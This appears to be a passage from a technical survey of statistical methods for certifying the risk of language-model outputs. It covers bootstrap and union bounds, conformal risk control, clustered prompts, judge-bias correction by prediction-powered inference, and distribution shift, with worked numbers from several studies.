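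Unlike prompts, thresholds have an obvious order. Many systems answer only when a confidence score is at or above a threshold, so a high threshold releases only the most confident answers. The evaluator can start with a high threshold and lower it step by step. An earlier version of Kotte's software searched the whole grid of thresholds without the stopping rule, and Kotte had to recompute the results.

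### Bootstrapping the largest error

The union bound allows for the worst possible dependence between candidates. But prompts tested on the same queries tend to fail on the same queries, and 25 prompts that always failed together would need no correction. A bootstrap can measure this correlation and use it to tighten the bound.

Write Rⱼ for the true risk of candidate j and mⱼ for its sample mean. Guo and colleagues consider the largest underestimate among all candidates,

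T = max over j of (Rⱼ − mⱼ).

If q is the 1−δ quantile of T, then mⱼ + q is at or above Rⱼ for every candidate at once, with probability at least 1−δ. The true q is unknown, so they approximate it by simulation. For independent, equally weighted outputs, the method works as follows:

1. Draw one random number per query from a standard normal distribution, and use the same number for all candidates.
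2. For each candidate, multiply each loss's deviation from mⱼ by the query's random number, and average the products over the queries.
3. Record the largest of these averages.
4. Repeat many times and take the 1−δ quantile of the recorded values as q.

Sharing the random numbers preserves the correlation between candidates. The table shows the resulting margin for 25 prompts with normal errors, equal standard errors, and the same correlation between every pair.

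| Method, 95% confidence | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no selection | 1.64 |
| Bootstrap, correlation 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Bootstrap, correlation 0.8 | 2.40 |
| Bootstrap, correlation 0.5 | 2.71 |
| Bootstrap, independent prompts | 2.87 |
| Union bound | 2.88 |

The union bound needs about 44% more queries than the bootstrap for the same margin at a correlation of 0.8, but only 13% more at 0.5. If all 25 prompts have toxicity rates near 5%, the bootstrap at a correlation of 0.8 certifies a prompt with up to 25 toxic replies, compared with 21 for the exact union bound. Only half of this gain comes from the correlation. Even with independent prompts, the bootstrap would allow 23, because it computes the standard error at the observed rate rather than at the 7.5% being tested.

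Guo and colleagues prove that the coverage of their bound approaches 1−δ as the sample grows, for a fixed, finite set of candidates. They don't claim a finite-sample guarantee. If no candidate has a failure, every deviation is 0, so the shared margin q is also 0. The ordinary bootstrap has the same defect. A candidate with no failures gets a larger margin when other candidates have failures, because q comes from the candidates that vary most.

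The shared margin q can also be far too wide for prompts that rarely fail. Suppose 24 prompts fail 1% of the time and one fails 50% of the time. With 500 queries, the bad prompt alone raises q to at least 0.037, while a union bound with the normal approximation would give the good prompts a margin of about 0.013. Dividing each candidate's error by its own standard error would fix this, but a candidate with no observed failures would then have a standard error of 0 and no margin.

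### A guarantee on the average risk

Some selection methods promise less and so allow more. *Conformal risk control*, another method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, picks the most permissive threshold at which

(n × m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where m is the mean loss of the n test outputs at that threshold. In effect it adds one imaginary output with the maximum loss of 1.

To prove this, suppose the evaluator could choose the threshold from the n test outputs and the next output together, so that these n + 1 losses average at most α. The next output is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most α. In practice the evaluator doesn't know the next loss, so the rule uses the largest possible value for it, which gives a threshold at least as strict. If a stricter threshold never raises any output's loss, the expected loss stays at or below α.

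This guarantee holds at every sample size, but only on average over all the test samples the evaluator might have drawn. For example, a filter for harmful outputs might have a target of 2%, 500 test outputs and a fine grid of thresholds. The loss is 1 for each harmful output the filter releases and 0 for everything else.

| | Average guarantee | 95% confidence, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs allowed in the test sample | 9 | 4 |
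| Average true risk of the chosen threshold | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of samples in which the true risk exceeds 2% | 46% | 2.8% |

The average guarantee permits a filter that lets through twice as much harm. The average may be the right quantity for a company that recalibrates the filter every day on fresh data, because the good and bad days cancel out. But a company that calibrates once and deploys the filter for a year has a 46% chance of exceeding its target for the whole year.

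The method in *Taming Variability*, which averages losses with random bootstrap weights, has this weaker kind of guarantee, and the guarantee holds at every sample size despite the bootstrap. You can't tell from a method's name which guarantee it has. Kotte, for example, uses "conformal risk control" for a procedure with the stronger guarantee, which limits the probability of exceeding the target.

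Guo and colleagues compared the approaches on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. An earlier project had split the answers into claims and checked each against a reference answer. A filter drops claims with low confidence scores, and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, a method with an average guarantee kept the most claims but exceeded the target too often for a high-probability guarantee. Learn Then Test and the bootstrap both met the target in enough splits at δ = 0.2, and of these two, the bootstrap kept more of the true claims.

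Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the concentration inequalities in Learn Then Test. The experiment can't establish this, because their method differs from Learn Then Test in both the bound and how it handles many thresholds. It would have been useful to test a betting bound as well. An exact binomial bound wouldn't apply, because the loss is the share of false claims, which can fall between 0 and 1.

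### Prompt Risk Control on three tasks

*Prompt Risk Control* was an early application of these ideas to language models. Zollo and colleagues ran three main experiments, all at 95% confidence.

| Task | Model | Outputs per prompt | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | CodeLlama 7B | 500 | Mean |
| Chatbot replies | Flan-T5-XXL | 3,500 | VaR at level 0.925 |
| Summarising patients' questions | Falcon 40B | 500 | Gini coefficient |

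Only the programming task compares two bounds on the mean. The model gets ten attempts at each problem, and the loss is 0 if any attempt passes all the unit tests. Over 100 random draws of 500 problems, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound was tighter than Hoeffding's and close to the average loss on the remaining problems. This experiment used a single prompt, so it didn't need a correction for selection.

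The chatbot experiment shows that choosing a prompt by average quality can miss toxic replies. Zollo and colleagues tested 20 prompts and scored the replies for helpfulness and toxicity. The prompt with the most helpful replies exceeded the toxicity limit of 0.05 on held-out queries. One of its replies, at the 0.925 quantile of its toxicity scores, suggested using a bomb to sabotage a roller coaster. The most helpful certified prompt stayed within the limit, and the model refused the same request with that prompt.

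For this task they used a Berk–Jones envelope, although a counting bound with a union correction would probably have been tighter. With 3,500 replies per prompt, selecting among prompts loosens the bound only slightly in any case. In the example with 25 prompts, selection would lower the highest toxic share that passes from about 6.7% for a single prompt to 6.2%. With 500 replies per prompt, it would lower that share from 5.4% to 4.2%.

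In the medical task, the Gini coefficient measures how unequally the losses are spread over patients. It is 0 if all losses are equal and approaches 1 if a few patients bear all of them. The prompt with the best summaries on average did not meet the limit on inequality, so the organisation would have to give up some average quality to meet it.

The method can also return no prompt. On two sets of news articles, Llama 2 7B had losses of 0.80 to 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. No statistical method could certify a low risk for a model with losses this high, and the bounds, especially those on tail risks, were too close to 1 to be informative.

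Zollo and colleagues' procedure lets an evaluator swap in a tighter bound without changing the other steps. *HyPAC*, the method for sending some questions to human annotators, also lets the evaluator choose the bound. The choice still matters, as Kotte's much larger experiment shows.

### Certificates at strict and relaxed targets

Kotte, an independent researcher, tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight data sets. The tasks were finding names in text, answering questions, taking multiple-choice tests and extracting data as JSON, a structured text format. The risk is the mean loss of the answers the system releases. Kotte tried up to six kinds of score, such as the share of ten repeated answers that agree with the main one.

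The 179 combinations of model, data set and score, each with four strict targets from 5% to 20%, make 716 configurations. For each configuration, Kotte put 60% of the data in a calibration set and tested up to 200 thresholds in a fixed order at δ = 0.1. A threshold was eligible only if it released at least 20 calibration answers. The table counts the combinations with at least one certified threshold.

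| Target | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| 10% | 9 | 17 | 19 |
| 15% | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| 20% | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| *All strict targets* | *51* | *72* | *80* |
| 25% | 31 | 30 | 33 |
| 30% | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| 40% | 57 | 48 | 55 |

The betting bound certified 29 more configurations than Hoeffding's at the strict targets, 22 of them at targets of 5% or 10%. At a target of 20%, it certified only one more than Hoeffding's. The counts hardly changed when Kotte repeated the experiment with four other random splits.

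Above 20%, Hoeffding's simple bound overtakes empirical Bernstein, for the reason given by the reversal frontier. It also slightly beats betting at 30% and 40%. Kotte concludes that an evaluator needs both Hoeffding and betting to certify as many systems as possible. But running both and accepting either result gives an unsafe system two chances to pass. With the formulas used here, the error probability could reach 15% instead of 10%, so the evaluator would have to split δ between the two bounds.

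The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is a better solution because it certifies everything Hoeffding's bound does and needs no second test. On the strict grid, it certified 94 configurations, including all that any of the other three bounds certified. Kotte still keeps the other three bounds for the main results because they had fewer violations on the test data.

The choice of bound mattered more than the confidence level. Raising the permitted error δ from 0.05 to 0.20 increased Hoeffding's count only from 48 to 58. Switching from Hoeffding to Hoeffding–Bentkus at δ = 0.1 added 43 to the count.

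### Most of the gain comes from one data set

The JSON data set accounts for 47 of the 51 certificates from the Hoeffding bound and 72 of the 80 from the betting bound. On the other seven data sets combined, the three bounds certified 4, 7 and 8 of 628 configurations. At targets of 5% and 10%, none of the bounds certified any configuration outside JSON.

The JSON task has only 600 examples and a mean loss of 3.3%, while the mean losses on the other data sets range from 33% to 80%. Kotte acknowledges that the examples follow templates, which may make them unusually easy. The 716 configurations also reuse the same outputs with different scores and targets. The experiment therefore gives clear evidence that tighter bounds help on this task, but much weaker evidence about how often they would help on others.

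Kotte explains the low counts elsewhere by a limit on any method that withholds answers. Let μ be the mean loss of all answers and p the share released. The released answers may contribute at most αp to μ, and the withheld ones at most 1 − p, since no loss exceeds 1. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the share withheld must satisfy

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

For the 72-billion-parameter model, the mean loss on one set of news articles is 24%, so it must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% target. For the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, the minimum is 35.6%. Using a better model lowers this minimum, but tightening the bound does not.

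The limit doesn't explain why a system gets no certificate at all, because withholding 16% or even 36% of the answers would be allowed. One reason is that the confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Another is that the thresholds are tested in a fixed order, starting with the one that releases the fewest answers. If that first set of answers is too small, the threshold fails the test even when every answer is correct, and testing stops.

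| Target | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting | Hoeffding–Bentkus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 141 | 95 | 45 |
| 10% | 150 | 71 | 49 | 22 |
| 20% | 38 | 36 | 26 | 11 |

The table gives the size of the smallest first set that can pass at δ = 0.1 if it contains no errors, using the formulas in Kotte's experiment. Hoeffding's bound needs 600 answers for a 5% target, but the JSON calibration set has only 360, so Hoeffding's count of 0 there was certain in advance. For a 10% target, Hoeffding's bound can't give any certificate when the first set has 20 to 149 answers, even if a lower threshold would have released 1,000 answers with hardly any errors.

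Kotte's counts therefore partly measure how well each bound performs on a small first set. An evaluator can reduce this problem by raising the minimum from 20 to a number large enough for the chosen bound to pass. The procedure remains valid if the evaluator fixes this minimum before looking at the losses. However, a larger first set includes less confident answers, which are more likely to be wrong.

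Dividing δ among all 200 thresholds would avoid the early stop but would widen the margins, especially on small data sets. With 360 calibration answers, Hoeffding's margin would rise from 0.065 to 0.107, which is already above a 10% target, so Hoeffding's bound couldn't certify that target on JSON.

### Fewer withheld answers and less calibration data

A tighter bound can certify a lower threshold, so the system withholds fewer answers. On the 51 configurations that all three main bounds certified, the system withheld 7.6% of test answers with Hoeffding, 6.9% with empirical Bernstein and 6.2% with betting. Betting's gain over Hoeffding is modest, at about 14 more answers allowed per 1,000 questions. Averaged over all the configurations that each bound certified, the share withheld was higher with betting, at 11.5%, because betting also certified harder cases.

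The saving in calibration data was larger. Kotte repeated the experiment with different shares of the data set aside for calibration, using three random splits for each. The table gives the proportion of the 716 configurations that each bound certified.

| Data used for calibration | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
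| 40% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 55% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 11.4% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% |

The betting bound certified slightly more configurations with 25% of the data than Hoeffding's bound did with 70%. With 10% of the data, the JSON calibration set has 60 answers, and Hoeffding's margin is 15.8 percentage points. Only one of the four strict targets, 20%, is above this margin, so Hoeffding's bound could certify at most a quarter of the JSON configurations.

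Combining several confidence scores into one didn't help. Kotte trained a combined score on separate data, and it ranked answers slightly better on average, but every configuration certified with it could also be certified with a single score. Setting aside training data halved the calibration set, which may have hidden a small benefit.

### Few violations on one pool of data

In the main split, no configuration certified by any of the three main bounds had a mean loss above the target on the test data. Over five splits, Hoeffding had one violation among 261 certificates, empirical Bernstein one among 361 and betting one among 409, all from the same configuration. Hoeffding–Bentkus had six among 479. These rates are all far below the permitted 10%, but they are weak evidence that the bounds achieve their stated coverage.

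A violation is unlikely when the true risk is far below the target, whatever the bound. Most certificates come from the JSON task, where the mean loss is 3.3% and the targets go up to 20%. Comparing the sample mean with the target, with no margin for error, would also have produced few violations there. Testing coverage requires systems whose true risk is at or just above the target.

The five splits are also far from independent. Each puts 60% of the same data into the calibration set, so any two calibration sets share about 60% of their answers. Kotte warns that the pooled results show consistency and are not independent replications, but the confidence intervals for the violation rates are computed as if every certificate were an independent trial.

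More splits don't solve this problem. Suppose a model fails on average once in 1,000 outputs, and the evaluator's pool of 1,000 happens to contain no failures. The bootstrap bound is then 0 in every split, which is below the true risk. But the test half contains no failures either, so the evaluator counts no violations, however many splits there are. The 1,000 splits in Guo and colleagues' medical experiment have the same limitation.

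Comparisons with methods that lack a guarantee also need care. Kotte reports that thresholds tuned without a guarantee exceeded a 10% target in 7.5% to 12.5% of cases, while certified systems never did. But the uncertified methods were tested on all 40 pairs of model and data set, while the certified figure excludes every system that failed certification. This selection also explains why the certified systems withheld only 7.5% of answers and the others about 85%.

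Simulated losses with a known mean avoid these problems. Kotte ran such a simulation for Hoeffding–Bentkus, with 400,000 draws and a true risk equal to the target. In the worst case, the bound certified the target in 7.7% of draws. This is within the permitted 10% but many times higher than the violation rates on the real data.

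## When outputs are not independent, judges err or the population changes

The simulation at the end of the last section used independent draws, correct losses and a population that stayed the same. Real evaluations often lack at least one of these. An evaluator can usually account for dependence between outputs, but the bound is then based on a much smaller sample. A small set of human labels can correct for a judge's mistakes. If the population changes in an unknown way, no calculation on the old sample gives a valid bound.

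### Fifty prompts with ten answers each

Suppose an evaluator draws 50 prompts at random, samples ten answers to each and reports a bound for 500 outputs. The 500 losses aren't independent, because a prompt that leads to one harmful answer is likely to lead to more.

In an extreme case, 4% of the prompts in the population always produce harm and the rest never do. A sample of 50 prompts contains no harmful ones 13% of the time and exactly one 27% of the time. With 10 outputs per prompt, the evaluator then sees 0 or 10 failures among 500 outputs, and Clopper–Pearson gives an upper bound of 0.6% or 3.4%. Both are below the true rate of 4%, so the nominal 95% bound is too low in 40% of samples. Hoeffding's bound is looser at low rates, but it can also fall short of 95% confidence. If half of all prompts always produce harm and the rest never do, it is too low in 24% of samples.

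Betting bounds remain valid under some kinds of dependence, but not when the sample includes several answers to the same prompt, because after one harmful answer the next answer to that prompt has a higher expected loss than R.

The population of interest determines whether the dependence matters. If the evaluator cares only about these 50 prompts, the randomness comes from the model alone, and Hoeffding's bound with n = 500 is valid for the average risk on them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction for AI agents. More attempts at the same tasks can make the estimate of the benchmark's own average as precise as one likes, but they don't measure performance on tasks outside the benchmark or correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

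### One average per prompt

The evaluator can get a valid bound for the whole population of prompts by averaging the ten losses for each prompt and treating the 50 averages as the sample. The averages lie between 0 and 1, they are independent if the prompts are, and each has expected value R. Every bound for graded losses therefore applies with n = 50.

| No failures in 500 outputs, 95% confidence | Counting 500 (invalid) | Counting 50 prompts |
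|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.055 | 0.173 |
| Lowest possible valid bound | 0.006 | 0.058 |

No valid method can go below 0.058 here without an assumption about how much prompts differ. In the extreme case, nine of the ten answers are copies of the first and add no information.

Repeating a prompt helps when its answers vary, but only with bounds that use the variance. If 50 of the 500 outputs fail, Hoeffding's bound on the per-prompt averages is 0.273 however the failures are distributed. If the failures are spread as expected when every prompt has the same 10% failure rate, the averages all lie fairly close to 0.10, and the betting bound, staking 90% of the maximum, is about 0.16.

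Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the overall average for N prompts and k answers each:

variance = (τ² + w/k) / N,

where τ² is the variance of the true failure rate between prompts and w is the average variance of single answers within a prompt. More answers per prompt shrink only the second term. In their worked example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, and its success rates on the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but the correct estimate is 0.073. By the formula, a single attempt per task would give about 0.112 and unlimited attempts 0.065, while 400 different tasks attempted once each would give 0.025.

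The evaluator also has to know which outputs may depend on each other. If a program generated 500 prompts from 20 templates, the safe choice is to average the scores within each template, which leaves n = 20.

### Resampling prompts, answers or both

The ordinary bootstrap has the same problem if it resamples the 500 outputs individually. A *cluster* bootstrap instead draws whole prompts with replacement and keeps all ten answers to each. A *hierarchical* bootstrap draws prompts the same way, then draws ten answers with replacement from each prompt's ten.

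The job-search company Indeed compared these methods in July 2026 with a simulated classifier that picks the right label 70% of the time. The table shows results for two-sided 95% intervals over 2,000 trials. Each trial used 200 inputs, with five runs per input except in the first row.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| One run per input, ordinary bootstrap | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 95.2% | 0.059 |
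| Hierarchical bootstrap | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Cluster bootstrap using one random run per input | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Bootstrap of the most common label in five runs | 0.0% | 0.089 |

The hierarchical intervals are too wide because they count the variation between runs twice. Each input's average already contains that variation, so resampling inputs reproduces it, and resampling runs adds it again. The last method fails because it estimates the accuracy of a majority vote, which is the correct target only for a product that takes a vote instead of running the model once. With two possible labels and 70% accuracy on every input, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time.

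Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion about the hierarchical bootstrap. She simulated classifiers with 90% accuracy on texts by 5 to 50 people, where accuracy varied from person to person. With about 30 texts per person, an interval that treated all texts as independent contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. For 20 people, coverage was 91.7% with the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% with the hierarchical bootstrap. With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, and the hierarchical bootstrap was too conservative.

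The number of clusters probably explains most of the disagreement. Indeed used at least 100 inputs. With only 20 people, an interval should be about 10% wider than the cluster bootstrap's even for normally distributed data, because 20 people are too few to estimate the variance well. The hierarchical bootstrap's good result looks partly like luck, because it counts the within-person variation twice, which happens to widen the interval by about 11% with 30 texts per person but by 22% with three.

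Both studies use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. If it equals c, then k answers per prompt shrink the interval from one answer per prompt by a factor of

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k).

Indeed estimated c for the difference between answering real multiple-choice questions directly and reasoning first. The estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.89 across five small models and two subjects. Five runs shrink the interval by more than half when c is 0, but by only about 5% when c is 0.89. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs and using them to estimate c.

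Anglin uses the same quantity to adjust intervals computed from a formula, replacing n with an effective sample size of n / (1 + c(k − 1)). For 500 outputs from 50 prompts, the effective sample size is 263 at c = 0.1 and 91 at c = 0.5. A further correction accounts for a small number of clusters. In Anglin's simulations, the adjusted Wilson interval had close to 95% coverage.

None of these adjustments gives a finite-sample guarantee. If a sample contains no failures, c can't be estimated because the outcomes don't vary, and the plain cluster and hierarchical bootstraps both give an upper bound of 0.

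### Models of the whole hierarchy

Agent evaluations often have more than two levels. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate computer programs. For each program, it resamples scenarios, then settings of the environment, then repeated attempts. It doesn't resample the programs, so the interval doesn't cover how the agent would perform on a new program.

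An alternative is a Bayesian hierarchical model, which gives each prompt or task its own success rate and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. It estimates the rates and the distribution together. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) points out that such a model can also include correlations between tasks, which the bootstrap in that paper does not account for. But the evaluator has to choose a prior distribution and do a harder computation.

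*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, compared a simple interval, a bootstrap of individual items, a cluster bootstrap and a Bayesian hierarchical regression on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. The first two methods, which ignore the hierarchical structure, gave biased estimates that could make two models look different when they aren't. The cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the regression's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

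Stability is a weaker property than coverage, because an estimate that relies heavily on a model's assumptions changes little when data are removed, even if the assumptions are wrong. For rare harm, the assumed distribution of failure rates matters most where there are hardly any data to check it.

### F1 and other statistics that are not averages

Some evaluations report a statistic with no loss for each output behind it. The F1 score of a classifier, for example one that flags harmful text, is

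F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Hoeffding's inequality applies to an average of independent losses, but F1 is a ratio in which both parts vary. The effect of one mistake depends on the other outputs. With 45 correct flags and 10 mistakes, one more miss lowers F1 from 0.90 to 0.89. With 4 correct flags and one mistake, it lowers F1 from 0.89 to 0.80.

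The bootstrap is the usual choice here. Anglin simulated F1 scores with 10% of texts in the category of interest. With 30 to 100 texts, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300, coverage was often still below 95%.

She proposes adding one imaginary text of each kind (a correct flag, a false alarm, a miss and a correct non-flag) before resampling. This *pseudo-count* bootstrap almost always had about 95% coverage. F1 ignores the correct non-flag, and the other three added texts have an F1 of 0.5, so they pull the estimate towards 0.5. Every simulated classifier had a precision and recall of at least 0.5, so this pull never exaggerated a classifier's performance, but it would for one with a true F1 of 0.2.

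For pass/fail losses, the pseudo-count bootstrap adds one pass and one failure to the data. It gives a one-sided 95% bound of 0.020 on sample A and just under 0.006 on sample B. The sample B result is barely above the lowest valid bound. The sample A result is slightly below Clopper–Pearson's 0.021, so the method isn't finite-sample valid, though it comes close.

An evaluator can get a finite-sample bound on F1 by testing candidate values for 1 − F1. For each candidate α, the evaluator scores a text as 1 − α if the classifier made a mistake on it, −2α if the classifier correctly flagged it, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is above zero exactly when the true 1 − F1 is above α, so the evaluator can use any bound for the mean of a variable with a known range to test the candidate.

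Suppose a classifier has 45 correct flags, 5 false alarms and 5 misses among 500 texts, for an F1 of 0.90. This method gives a 95% lower confidence bound on the true F1 of 0.49 with Hoeffding and 0.80 with a betting bound at half the maximum stake. The percentile and pseudo-count bootstraps give about 0.83 to 0.85, so the guarantee lowers the bound substantially with Hoeffding but only slightly with betting.

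Kotte avoids the problem by computing F1 separately for each text and averaging 1 − F1 over the texts. Each text's 1 − F1 is an ordinary graded loss, so all the earlier bounds apply to the average. But this average is a different quantity, because a text with one name counts as much as a text with twenty.

### A tight bound on the wrong loss

Many of the experiments so far used an automatic judge to compute the loss. For example, the chatbot experiment by Zollo and colleagues bounds Detoxify's toxicity scores, which may differ from human judgments of toxicity.

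Suppose 3% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the judge misses half of them and raises no false alarms. On 50,000 outputs it flags about 750, and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 1.6%. The evaluator then certifies that the model meets a 2% target, although its true rate is 3%. Scoring more outputs makes this error more likely, because the bound converges to 1.5%, the rate at which the judge flags outputs.

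Arawjo simulated comparisons based on raw judge scores and found that close agreement with human raters, a common defence of using a judge, doesn't rule out false positives, meaning significant differences where none exist. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The risk also remained for pass/fail scores when agreement was measured with Cohen's κ, a standard measure.

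A likely reason is that high agreement means little random noise, which makes a small systematic bias easy to detect. Suppose a judge adds 0.02 to one system's scores because its answers are longer. Over 500 paired questions, this bias is 4.5 standard errors if the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.9 if the standard deviation is 0.5. The more precise judge therefore almost always produces a significant but false result.

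Arawjo also demonstrates the problem using a real judge whose agreement with human raters counts as "substantial". The judge produced a highly significant but entirely false finding, despite precautions such as combining several judges and checking them on held-out data.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's bias and removes it. Let J be the judge's score for an output and X the loss that a human would assign. The true risk is

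R = E[J] + E[X − J].

The evaluator estimates the first term from a large number N of judged outputs and the second from a small number n that humans have also labelled. If the judge is too lenient by 0.015 on average, the second term adds 0.015 back. The labelled outputs must be a random sample from the same population, so labelling only cases where the judge seems unsure would bias the correction.

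In the standard asymptotic form, the upper bound is

U = m + d + z√(s²/N + v²/n),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores, d and v are those of X − J on the labelled outputs, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. An accurate judge makes v small, so the bound can be much tighter than one from the n human labels alone.

A poor judge can make v larger than the standard deviation of the human labels. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies J by a weight estimated from the data. If ρ is the correlation between judge and human scores and N is very large, the best weight reduces the variance by a fraction ρ². Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. A ρ² of 0.4 has the same effect as collecting about 67% more human labels, while a ρ² of 0.2 has the same effect as collecting only 25%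 more. With few labels the estimated weight is unreliable, so Arawjo pulls it towards a more stable value and allows for its sampling error.

The asymptotic bound has the familiar defect that it can fail to account for rare judge errors. Suppose the judge overlooks harm in 0.5% of all outputs. A sample of 100 human-labeled outputs then has a 61% chance of containing no such case. If the judge also raised no false alarms in that sample, d and v are both 0, and the bound is barely above the judge's average.

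### A guarantee for judged outputs

For pass/fail losses, the earlier tools are enough to give a finite-sample version. The judge either flags or misses each harmful output, so R is at most the flag rate plus the miss rate. The evaluator bounds each rate with Clopper–Pearson at δ/2 and adds the two bounds.

The table compares this with using 500 human labels alone, for the case where the judge scores 50,000 outputs and agrees with the humans on all 500 that they labeled.

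| Observed rate of harm | 500 human labels only | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.069 | 0.059 |
| 1% | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The judge helps when harm is fairly common and slightly hurts when there is none. If neither the judge nor the humans find any harm, the limit of 1 − δ^(1/n) for an all-zero sample still holds, where n is the number of human labels. Even a million judged outputs don't lower this limit, because only human labels can reveal harm that the judge misses.

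Using Hoeffding's inequality for the correction would give a wider margin than ignoring the judge. The difference X − J runs from −1 to 1, twice the range of X, so with 500 labels the margin for the correction alone would be 0.12.

Arawjo's package requires at least 15 human labels. That may be enough to compare the average scores of two systems, but 15 labels without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%.

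### A new population

All the bounds apply only to the population that the evaluator sampled. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 500 ordinary queries, which bounds its risk at 0.006. If 10% of the queries after release are of a kind that the sample didn't contain, the model could fail on every one of them. The evaluator can then only bound the risk at 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1, or about 0.105, and even this requires knowing that the new kind makes up no more than 10% of queries.

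Kotte set systems' confidence thresholds on one set of news articles or trivia questions, then tested the systems on another set without recalibrating them. The target was a mean loss of 10% on released answers, and the systems missed it in 14 of 16 transfers. These transfers involve only three pairs of data sets, so they are far from 16 independent tests. The new tasks were also much too hard for the target. The mean loss of all answers on them was between 40% and 84%, so any valid method would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers on the easiest task and at least 82% on the hardest.

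Kotte also tried *adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts the threshold after every answer. (The update rule printed in the paper lowers the threshold after a bad answer, which releases more answers, so it is presumably a misprint.) The method missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers at each of seven step sizes. It failed partly because it controls a different average, in which a withheld answer counts as a loss of 0. A system that withholds 80% of its answers and gets half of the rest wrong meets a 10% target on that average.

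Adaptation worked better for gradual change. When Kotte split data by their order to imitate drift over time, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases and adaptive ones missed it in 1 of 25.

A betting-based monitor met the target in all 16 transfers. It releases an answer only when the evidence so far certifies the risk on the new data. A monitor that releases nothing would also meet the target, but this one released 65% to 97% of the answers on easier data. It must be given the correct answer for every input, even when it withholds the system's answer, so in effect it keeps evaluating the system on the new population. Kotte proves that no method with access only to the losses of released answers can have such a guarantee under arbitrary change, unless it never releases anything.

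### Reweighting the old sample

If only the mix of prompts changes, the old losses can still be useful. Zollo and colleagues assume *covariate shift*, which means that the distribution of prompts may change but the distribution of the loss for any given prompt does not. They need scored outputs from the old population and unscored prompts from the new one, and proceed as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and use it to estimate a weight for each old prompt, equal to how much more common that prompt is in the new population. An interval around each weight covers the true value for all prompts at once with probability at least 1 − δw.
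2. Keep each old output with a probability proportional to its weight. The outputs that remain resemble a sample from the new population.
3. Compute a quantile bound from them at confidence 1 − δ.
4. Raise the bound to allow for errors in the weights. The final confidence is 1 − δ − δw.

If b is the largest weight, about one output in b remains. If the largest weight is 10, a sample of 500 shrinks to about 50.

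They tested this with 40,000 scored chatbot queries and 38,961 unscored queries from *red teaming*, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful replies. They wanted to bound the median toxicity on the red-team queries with 90% confidence. Without reweighting, the chatbot queries gave a bound of 0.00078, which was too low to be valid because the measured median was 0.00083. The reweighted bound was valid, but at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the measured median.

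This is a mild test. The unadjusted bound was too low by only 0.00005, and a median doesn't measure how toxic the worst replies are, which is the main concern in red teaming. A single comparison also can't measure coverage.

Covariate shift is also a strong assumption. It fails if the company changes the model or its temperature, or if human standards for judging harm change, because the same prompt then has a different loss. Reweighting also can't handle a kind of prompt that never occurs in the old population, such as an attack invented after the evaluation, because there are no old outputs to reweight. Even when the assumption holds, an accurate bound may only confirm that the system misses its target, as it would have in most of Kotte's transfers.
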